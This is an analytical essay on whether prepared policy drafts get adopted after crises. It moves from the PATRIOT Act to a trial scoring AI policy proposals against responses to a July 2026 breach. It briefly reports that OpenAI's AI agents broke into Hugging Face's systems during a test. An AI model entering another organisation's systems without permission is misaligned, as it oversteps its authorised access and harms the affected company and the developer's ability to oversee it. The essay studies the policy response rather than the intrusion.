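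For the second counterfactual, suppose nobody had written the bills of 1995 to 2000, but the same prosecutors were in office with the same complaints. Congress would almost certainly still have passed a law. On 17 September, two days before the department sent Congress its draft, Attorney General John Ashcroft was already asking for new powers by the end of the week. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The connecting principle is that after an attack on this scale, a government asks for the powers its investigators say they lack, and its legislature grants most of them. If that is right, other frightened governments should have done the same without America's earlier bills. Britain and Canada both passed large antiterrorism laws that December, though their officials may have had old drafts of their own.

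The old texts sped up one early step. On 13 September, two days after the attacks, the Senate approved an internet-tracing measure as an amendment to a spending bill. Kyl was among its supporters, and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that his colleagues had hardly had time to read it. The Senate could not easily have acted so quickly without an existing text. But the amendment never became law, and internet tracing was enacted only with the rest of the PATRIOT Act. In the six weeks between the attacks and the Act, officials and lawmakers also wrote the new purpose test and the expiry date. Since they had time to write new provisions, bargaining probably determined the date of the Act more than drafting did, and the old bills brought it forward by a few days at most.

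An effect on content is more plausible. Without the earlier bills, prosecutors would still have asked for internet tracing, but they might have asked for it in a different form, perhaps without nationwide orders. But Congress's choice among the old texts was political. In 2000 the House Judiciary Committee had also approved a bill, H.R. 5018, that would have required officials to give a judge specific facts before using a pen register. The PATRIOT Act kept the weaker rule, under which the judge must approve the order if an official certifies that the information is relevant. Both proposals were about a year old and dealt with the same device, and Congress adopted the one the Justice Department preferred.

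Congress set an expiry date for the new purpose test and the roving intelligence wiretaps, but not for internet tracing and delayed notice, the two clearest prepared proposals among the surveillance measures. Members may have been more comfortable with measures they had seen before. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because the temporary powers included most of those for intelligence investigations, whose history of abuse gave members another reason to worry.

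The record therefore suggests that without the earlier drafts, Congress would still have passed a surveillance law at nearly the same time that autumn, with somewhat different provisions on the subjects those drafts covered. gabsherm overstates the importance of existing proposals but may still be right about the importance of relationships, since the Justice Department wrote the text from which negotiations began.

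This conclusion could change, because the Justice Department's working files might contain either a copy of S. 2092 with the September changes marked on it or a list of powers that officials compiled from memory on 12 September. Text matching would not distinguish between these possibilities, and public documents can't either, partly because Congress skipped steps that usually leave a record. The Senate's leaders took their bill to the floor without a Judiciary Committee vote, and no conference committee wrote a report on the final text.

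### Whether anyone can check

A historian who writes that the September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act is making a counterfactual claim, because the sentence implies that without the attacks the Act would not have passed when it did. Some historians reject counterfactual analysis because nobody can rerun the autumn of 2001. A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that a historian "should never deal in speculations about what did not happen". *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) argues that factual and counterfactual arguments differ only in degree, because both rest on assumptions, a chain of logic and consistency with the evidence.

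Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but a counterfactual claim also has implications for what did happen. If old drafts shaped the PATRIOT Act's content, measures with old drafts should have undergone fewer changes in the negotiations than measures without them. The few provisions described here are inconclusive. Congress altered the purpose test, which was new, but it also put limits on delayed notice, which was old. A researcher could code every provision in the department's draft, including the rejected ones, and count the changes to each.

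Virmajoki doubts that such checks will ever rule out all but one version, since each school of thought will defend its own principles, and prefers to map the histories that different theories allow. This is sensible for someone preparing for a range of futures, but an advocate choosing between writing a draft and hiring a lobbyist still needs to know which history is more likely.

People also use counterfactuals to make themselves look good. Levy observes that political leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that would have followed any other choice. A think tank may be tempted to do the same by telling a funder that a law would not exist without its report. The funder could ask for the connecting principles in writing and ask a rival organisation to write the history without the report in it.

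Hindsight bias affects how people read old documents, and they can read only those that survive in the archives. When a government adopts a measure, officials file the papers and the draft's author keeps a copy. Few people keep an official's rough sketch of an alternative, or the notes of a meeting at which someone else suggested the same measure.

Fairfield and Charman point out that the evidence in a calculation includes the fact that the researcher managed to observe it. Suppose officials would certainly have sketched the measure themselves if a draft had not mattered, and would not have done so if it had. A researcher searches the archive and finds no sketch. If 90 per cent of such papers survive, this result is ten times as likely if the draft mattered as if it did not (1 / 0.1), which makes it stronger evidence than the memo and about as strong as the memo and the matching text together.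 If only 10 per cent survive, the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the empty search is very weak evidence.

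## Records made before a crisis: AI policy proposals and the incidents of 2026

To build a proposal register, researchers list the proposals before a crisis, lock the list, and later score what happened to every entry. This avoids both hindsight and the gaps in archives.

Medical research shows how much such a practice might matter. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published afterwards. Around 2000, researchers began to register trials publicly and declare their main outcome in advance. Other things changed too, but researchers who have named their main outcome can't quietly replace it with whichever result looks best.

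### Fixing the rules in advance

Each entry in a register has to be specific enough to score, such as a rule that developers must report serious incidents within 24 hours. A participating organisation should enter every measure it has drafted, including those it expects to fail. If it enters only its favourites, the register will have the same survivorship bias as a history of successful laws.

The people who run the register must also define the crisis before it happens. For AI, they might choose "an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, and its developer publicly confirms this". They then set a deadline and a strict standard for what counts as adoption.

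The register also needs improvised proposals for comparison. Nobody can list these in advance, but the register can set out beforehand the rule for collecting them, for example every bill, executive order and published plan on the subject from the first 90 days of a crisis.

The scoring should be blind. An assistant removes names, dates and logos so that the coders don't know who wrote a proposal or whether it is older than the crisis. Each coder then gets a proposal and a new law and judges whether the two contain the same measure. The assistant can also mix in decoys, such as proposals from a country whose debates the lawmakers never followed. If coders find a match for 5 per cent of the decoys, a match for 6 per cent of the real proposals means very little.

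### Three lists from before the attack

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No register of this kind seems to have existed, but several writers had already published dated lists of proposals, which allow a rough trial. The trial is much weaker than a real register because the lists and the crisis were chosen afterwards, when hindsight could bias the choice, and nobody scored the entries blind.

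The oldest list is in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, from February 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote the paper in response to politicians and researchers who wanted more evidence of harm before AI was regulated. They argued that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt rules that produce it, and listed 15 such measures, most of which would make developers document and report what they do. Their table shows seven governments' progress on these measures. The United States had one in place, a government AI institute, along with partial proposals for two more and nothing for the other 12.

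A month later, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) set out one measure in much more detail. Before releasing a powerful system, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, the developer might claim that the system can't help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, and then discover a non-specialist using it to do so. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary, and could then examine the system and order all relevant developers to improve their security. Ortega modelled each step on existing American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological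 research.

The list in Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay overlaps with the other two on reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They also wanted Congress to give a legal basis, more money and a wider mandate to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Their other suggestions included federal security standards for AI companies, easier sharing of safety information, and a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

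The trial covers only federal action in the United States, where OpenAI is based, and counts overlapping measures once. It excludes the government AI institute, which already existed, and the labelling of AI-generated content, which has no bearing on a cyberattack. It also excludes Winter and Bullock's general advice on flexible definitions and on federal laws that override state ones. Of the 21 remaining measures, 13 come from Casper and colleagues, four more from Ortega, and four more from Winter and Bullock.

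The crisis is dated from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, and the deadline is two years later. The scores below run only to 4 December 2026, so they are interim. Some laws that look like responses are excluded because they were signed or scheduled before the crisis. Illinois's governor signed the state's AI bill, SB 315, on 6 July, before the attack. European Union whistleblower protections began to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act in August, but the EU had set that date long before.

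| Prepared measure | List | Nearest equivalent by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register powerful models with the government | Casper and colleagues | Senate bill to license their release |
| Report internal risk assessments | Casper and colleagues | Voluntary internal controls in a White House accord |
| Require independent risk assessments | Casper and colleagues | Voluntary outside auditors in the same accord |
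| Report plans for reducing risks | Casper and colleagues | Federal bills |
| Document shutdown procedures | Casper and colleagues | House bill requiring a working shutdown |
| Let courts compare developers' safety documents | Casper and colleagues | California law making an audit relevant in court |
| Protect whistleblowers | Casper and colleagues | Federal bill from April |
| Report serious incidents | Casper and colleagues | Federal bills |
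| Write a national security case before release | Ortega | House draft requiring models to meet safety standards |
| Let an agency coordinate containment | Ortega | Federal bills with emergency powers |
| Give investigators access to the system | Ortega | House draft placing evaluators inside companies |
| Let an agency order security improvements | Ortega | House draft with binding safety standards |
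| Put CAISI on a legal footing | Winter and Bullock | House draft giving it new powers |
| Share safety information | Winter and Bullock | A US–China channel for AI incidents |

The other seven measures have no obvious equivalent. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to document their models' intended behaviour, their security, their computing power and the effects of their systems after release, and to share these documents with the authorities and, with redactions, the public. Winter and Bullock proposed the security standards and the reserve corps. A federal agency could have acted on either without attracting much notice, so these two scores are less certain.

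### What governments and companies did

| Response | Earliest known text | Legal force | Stated link to the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | None yet; in committee | Direct |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | Binding on auditors; audits optional | Governor cited "recent incidents" |
| Company pledges of embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | None | Not clear |
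| US–China incident channel | 25 September 2026 | None known | Not clear |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | None; voluntary | Not clear |

The most direct response was the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to report incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow down or shut down a system. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Two days is little time to write rules this detailed, so an earlier draft may exist. Without a dated copy of that draft, a register would have to list the bill as improvised.

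The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers systems that developers offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in one of OpenAI's own tests, with an unreleased model. Ortega had 16 months to prepare and his proposal is much more careful, but it has a similar gap because it covers only systems that are already public. He notes that developers could also write national security cases for systems they use internally, but does not include this in his plan.

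The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold. Winter and Bullock had warned in April that this threshold was already out of date by January 2025. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Lieu and Moran could easily have chosen the same round number independently, but if they borrowed it, they reused an old idea after critics had explained what was wrong with it.

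By early December, Congress had three broader bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast the companies increase their models' capabilities. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It developed from a draft published in June, so parts of it count as prepared. None has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

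The White House chose a voluntary accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed on at a meeting in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then. A historian could find a precedent in July 2023, when seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would have their models tested internally and by outsiders. But Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require independent assessments, which is a different measure from a promise that companies can abandon without penalty, even if the auditors do the same work.

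The other voluntary steps also match the three lists only loosely, if at all. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, committed his company to accepting outside evaluators on its premises, and OpenAI promised the same. None of the lists contains such a pledge. Winter and Bullock recommended sharing information about AI risks with the governments of close allies, whereas the US government announced a channel for AI incidents with China, its main rival in the field.

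### California's auditors

On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. These laws look like the best evidence that a crisis helped a prepared proposal, because they are binding. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado* quotes SB 813's sponsor, Jerry McNerney, as saying that the bill carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI. Newsom said that concerns about recent incidents reinforced what California had long recognised.

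These laws do much less than Casper and colleagues proposed. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that no AI company has to be audited. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates an optional credential for those who can show expertise in AI risks. If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. SB 813 is closer to the position of Winter and Bullock, who supported state-approved verification organisations but were mainly concerned with federal policy.

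The timing also has an ordinary explanation. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, so a bill introduced in early 2025 would have reached its final deadline then whatever OpenAI's agents had done. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day. Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto them. In the same weeks he signed laws on chatbots for children, automated dismissal of workers and labelling of AI-generated content, all of which can be explained without a cyberattack.

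A crisis effect is easier to see in Newsom's executive order, issued nine days after the signing. It moved some of the auditing system's deadlines forward by about a year. It also asked experts to consider placing auditors inside AI companies, a government-verified kill switch, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. If the policy was coming anyway, a crisis would be expected to speed it up like this. But the order followed a week of other alarming news about AI, which may have mattered more than an attack two months earlier.

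The same problem affects explanations of what Congress does. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that a House caucus on AI safety, formed in November, named the Hugging Face breach as one of its reasons. But LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that a Senate bill owed more to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. The Democrats also won both chambers in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. If the new Congress passes an AI law in 2027, supporters of Friedman will be able to attribute it to the breach, and supporters of Kingdon will be able to attribute it to the election.

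### The interim score

By 4 December none of the 21 measures seems to have become federal law. Three would count as adopted under a looser standard that accepts voluntary promises and requires only a similar subject: internal assessments, independent assessments and information sharing. The adoption rate is therefore 0 or 14 per cent, depending on the standard, which a real register would have set before July.

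The absence of any adoptions is also weak evidence that preparation failed. If each of 21 independent proposals had a 4 per cent chance of adoption, the chance that none would be adopted is 0.96^21, or 42 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it is 0.99^21, or 81 per cent, which is only about twice as likely. Four and a half months is also a short time for Congress, which by Winter and Bullock's count passed only 27 bills that became law in all of 2023.

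The accord, the pledges and the channel with China were all improvised and all took effect, but they are known mainly because they succeeded, so they are not a fair test of whether improvisation works better than preparation. The bills are a better sample, and so far the improvised ones have done no better than the prepared ones.

California's earlier record fits poorly with the crisis claim. In 2025, with no comparable attack, the state passed SB 53, which makes some developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects certain whistleblowers. These provisions roughly match three measures that Casper and colleagues had listed that February. Of the listed measures relevant to such an attack, the state added only optional audits in the months after the attack. One state's record is weak evidence, and the easier measures probably came first. Still, an advocate in California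 who had waited for a crisis would have missed the better opportunity in 2025.

### Whether a draft is worth its cost

Advocates have to decide what to prepare before any of these results are in. A simple rule states what they need to estimate:

gain = p(a₁ − a₀)v − c

Here p is the chance that a relevant crisis happens while the draft is still usable. The chance of adoption in that crisis is a₁ if somebody has prepared the measure and a₀ if nobody has. The value of adoption is v, and c is the cost of writing the draft and updating it.

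Suppose a crisis has a 30 per cent chance of happening (p), adopting the measure is worth $100 million to society (v), and preparing a draft costs $500,000 (c). If the draft raises the chance of adoption in a crisis from 1 to 4 per cent, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.03 × $100 million, or $900,000, which leaves a net gain of $400,000. If officials would have improvised the measure in 3 per cent of crises anyway, the benefit falls to $300,000 and the draft loses $200,000. To break even, the draft has to raise the chance of adoption in a crisis by at least c/(pv), or about 1.7 percentage points.

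Stories of successful drafts usually encourage people to think about a₁ and forget a₀. Neither number is known for AI policy.

The rule also leaves out adoption in calm times. If a draft raises the chance of adoption without a crisis by one percentage point, that adds 0.7 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $700,000, to the example. The advice to prepare could then be sound even if most of the benefit came from adoption in calm times. Also, v can be negative, since a badly chosen threshold may stay in a law for years. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to change once it is in place.

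Winter and Bullock make a related argument about public money. They think that if AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, governments should pay for almost any measure with even a 5 per cent chance of making the transition go better, provided that it doesn't hold back innovation. In the rule's terms, v is so large that c hardly matters. That may justify a large overall budget for preparation, but it doesn't help an advocate with little money choose between lobbying, research and public campaigns. All three appear worth their cost when v is enormous, so the advocate still has to know which of them raises the chance of adoption most per dollar.

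### How many proposals a test needs

Estimating a₁ − a₀ requires a great many proposals because adoption is rare. For a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₀(1 − a₀)] / (a₁ − a₀)²

With a₁ = 0.04 and a₀ = 0.01, this gives 7.84 × 0.0483 / 0.0009, or about 420 prepared proposals and 420 improvised ones. Researchers would expect governments to adopt about 17 of the prepared proposals and four of the improvised ones. Detecting a larger difference, such as adoption rates of 20 per cent and 10 per cent, would take only about 200 proposals in each group.

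The formula assumes that the proposals are independent, which they rarely are. The American Leadership in AI Act, which members of the House introduced in April 2026, packages more than 20 earlier proposals. If it passes, a register might record 20 successes from one final vote in Congress. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of proposals in each package and r measures how closely their outcomes are linked, from 0 for no link to 1 for proposals that always pass or fail together. With packages of 20 and r = 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, and each group needs about 2,000 proposals. If r were 1, each group would need 8,400.

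Proposals from a single crisis are also all made under the same president, amid the same news and any competing emergencies. Even with thousands of proposals from the summer of 2026, researchers could not tell whether preparation would also help after a different kind of incident or under another government. To find out, they need the register to cover many crises, and probably several countries.

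### Drafts or champions

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether they lack ready proposals or political support. Some worry that after a disaster the public will demand action and nobody will have a good answer ready. Politicians might then restrict the sale of AI systems but let companies go on training more dangerous ones. Chatham House's proposal for off-the-shelf treaties reflects this worry. Others reply that good proposals have been available for years and that governments ignore them because few politicians understand or care about the danger. They think the plans adopted in a crisis are those that already have champions in office and authors whom decision-makers trust. gabsherm's post on preparing for AI disasters combines the two positions, crediting both existing proposals and existing relationships.

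Both sides expect proposals with a draft and a champion to do best, and proposals with neither to do worst. They disagree mainly about proposals with a champion but no draft. Suppose governments adopt 8 per cent of the proposals that have both. If they also adopt 6 per cent of those with only a champion, because champions can get a text written quickly, drafting in advance adds only two percentage points. If they adopt 2 per cent, it adds six. Researchers could estimate this difference from a register that recorded each proposal's sponsors before the crisis. A list of sponsors made afterwards would be misleading, because politicians like to join a proposal once it looks likely to win.

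The months after the attack provide some evidence about what happens when champions have no draft ready. Lieu and Moran had a bill within two days. Hashim and colleagues write that vague statements from politicians had turned into concrete bill text within a few months. This suggests that once enough members of Congress want to act, they can find or write a text fairly soon. The bills still lack votes and a willing president. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and that passing legislation will probably be difficult even after the Democrats take control of Congress.

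Older proposals had similar trouble. The Biden administration wrote a complete draft of a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models report safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would have had to comply, each by sending an email every few months, and say that none of them objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after Trump took office and revoked the order behind it.

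But the Kill Switch Act is also evidence for the view that better drafts are needed. Its sponsors acted quickly, and the bill they wrote may not cover the event that prompted it. A specialist who had already thought about tests of unreleased models might have prevented that. Committed sponsors are not always enough to pass a bill, either. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating AI models. Winter and Bullock reported in April that people saw it as a way of sending a message, with no serious chance of passing.

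A funder could test the disagreement more directly by paying for 40 drafts of similar quality, spending extra money to find sponsors for 20 chosen at random, and following all 40 through the next few crises. Random choice matters because sponsors would otherwise pick the drafts most likely to succeed. The funder could then recruit sponsors for 40 other problems and have drafts ready for a random half. Eighty cases are too few to detect a small effect, but they might reveal a large one. The funder would also learn how much each draft and sponsor cost, which the argument so far has mostly left out.
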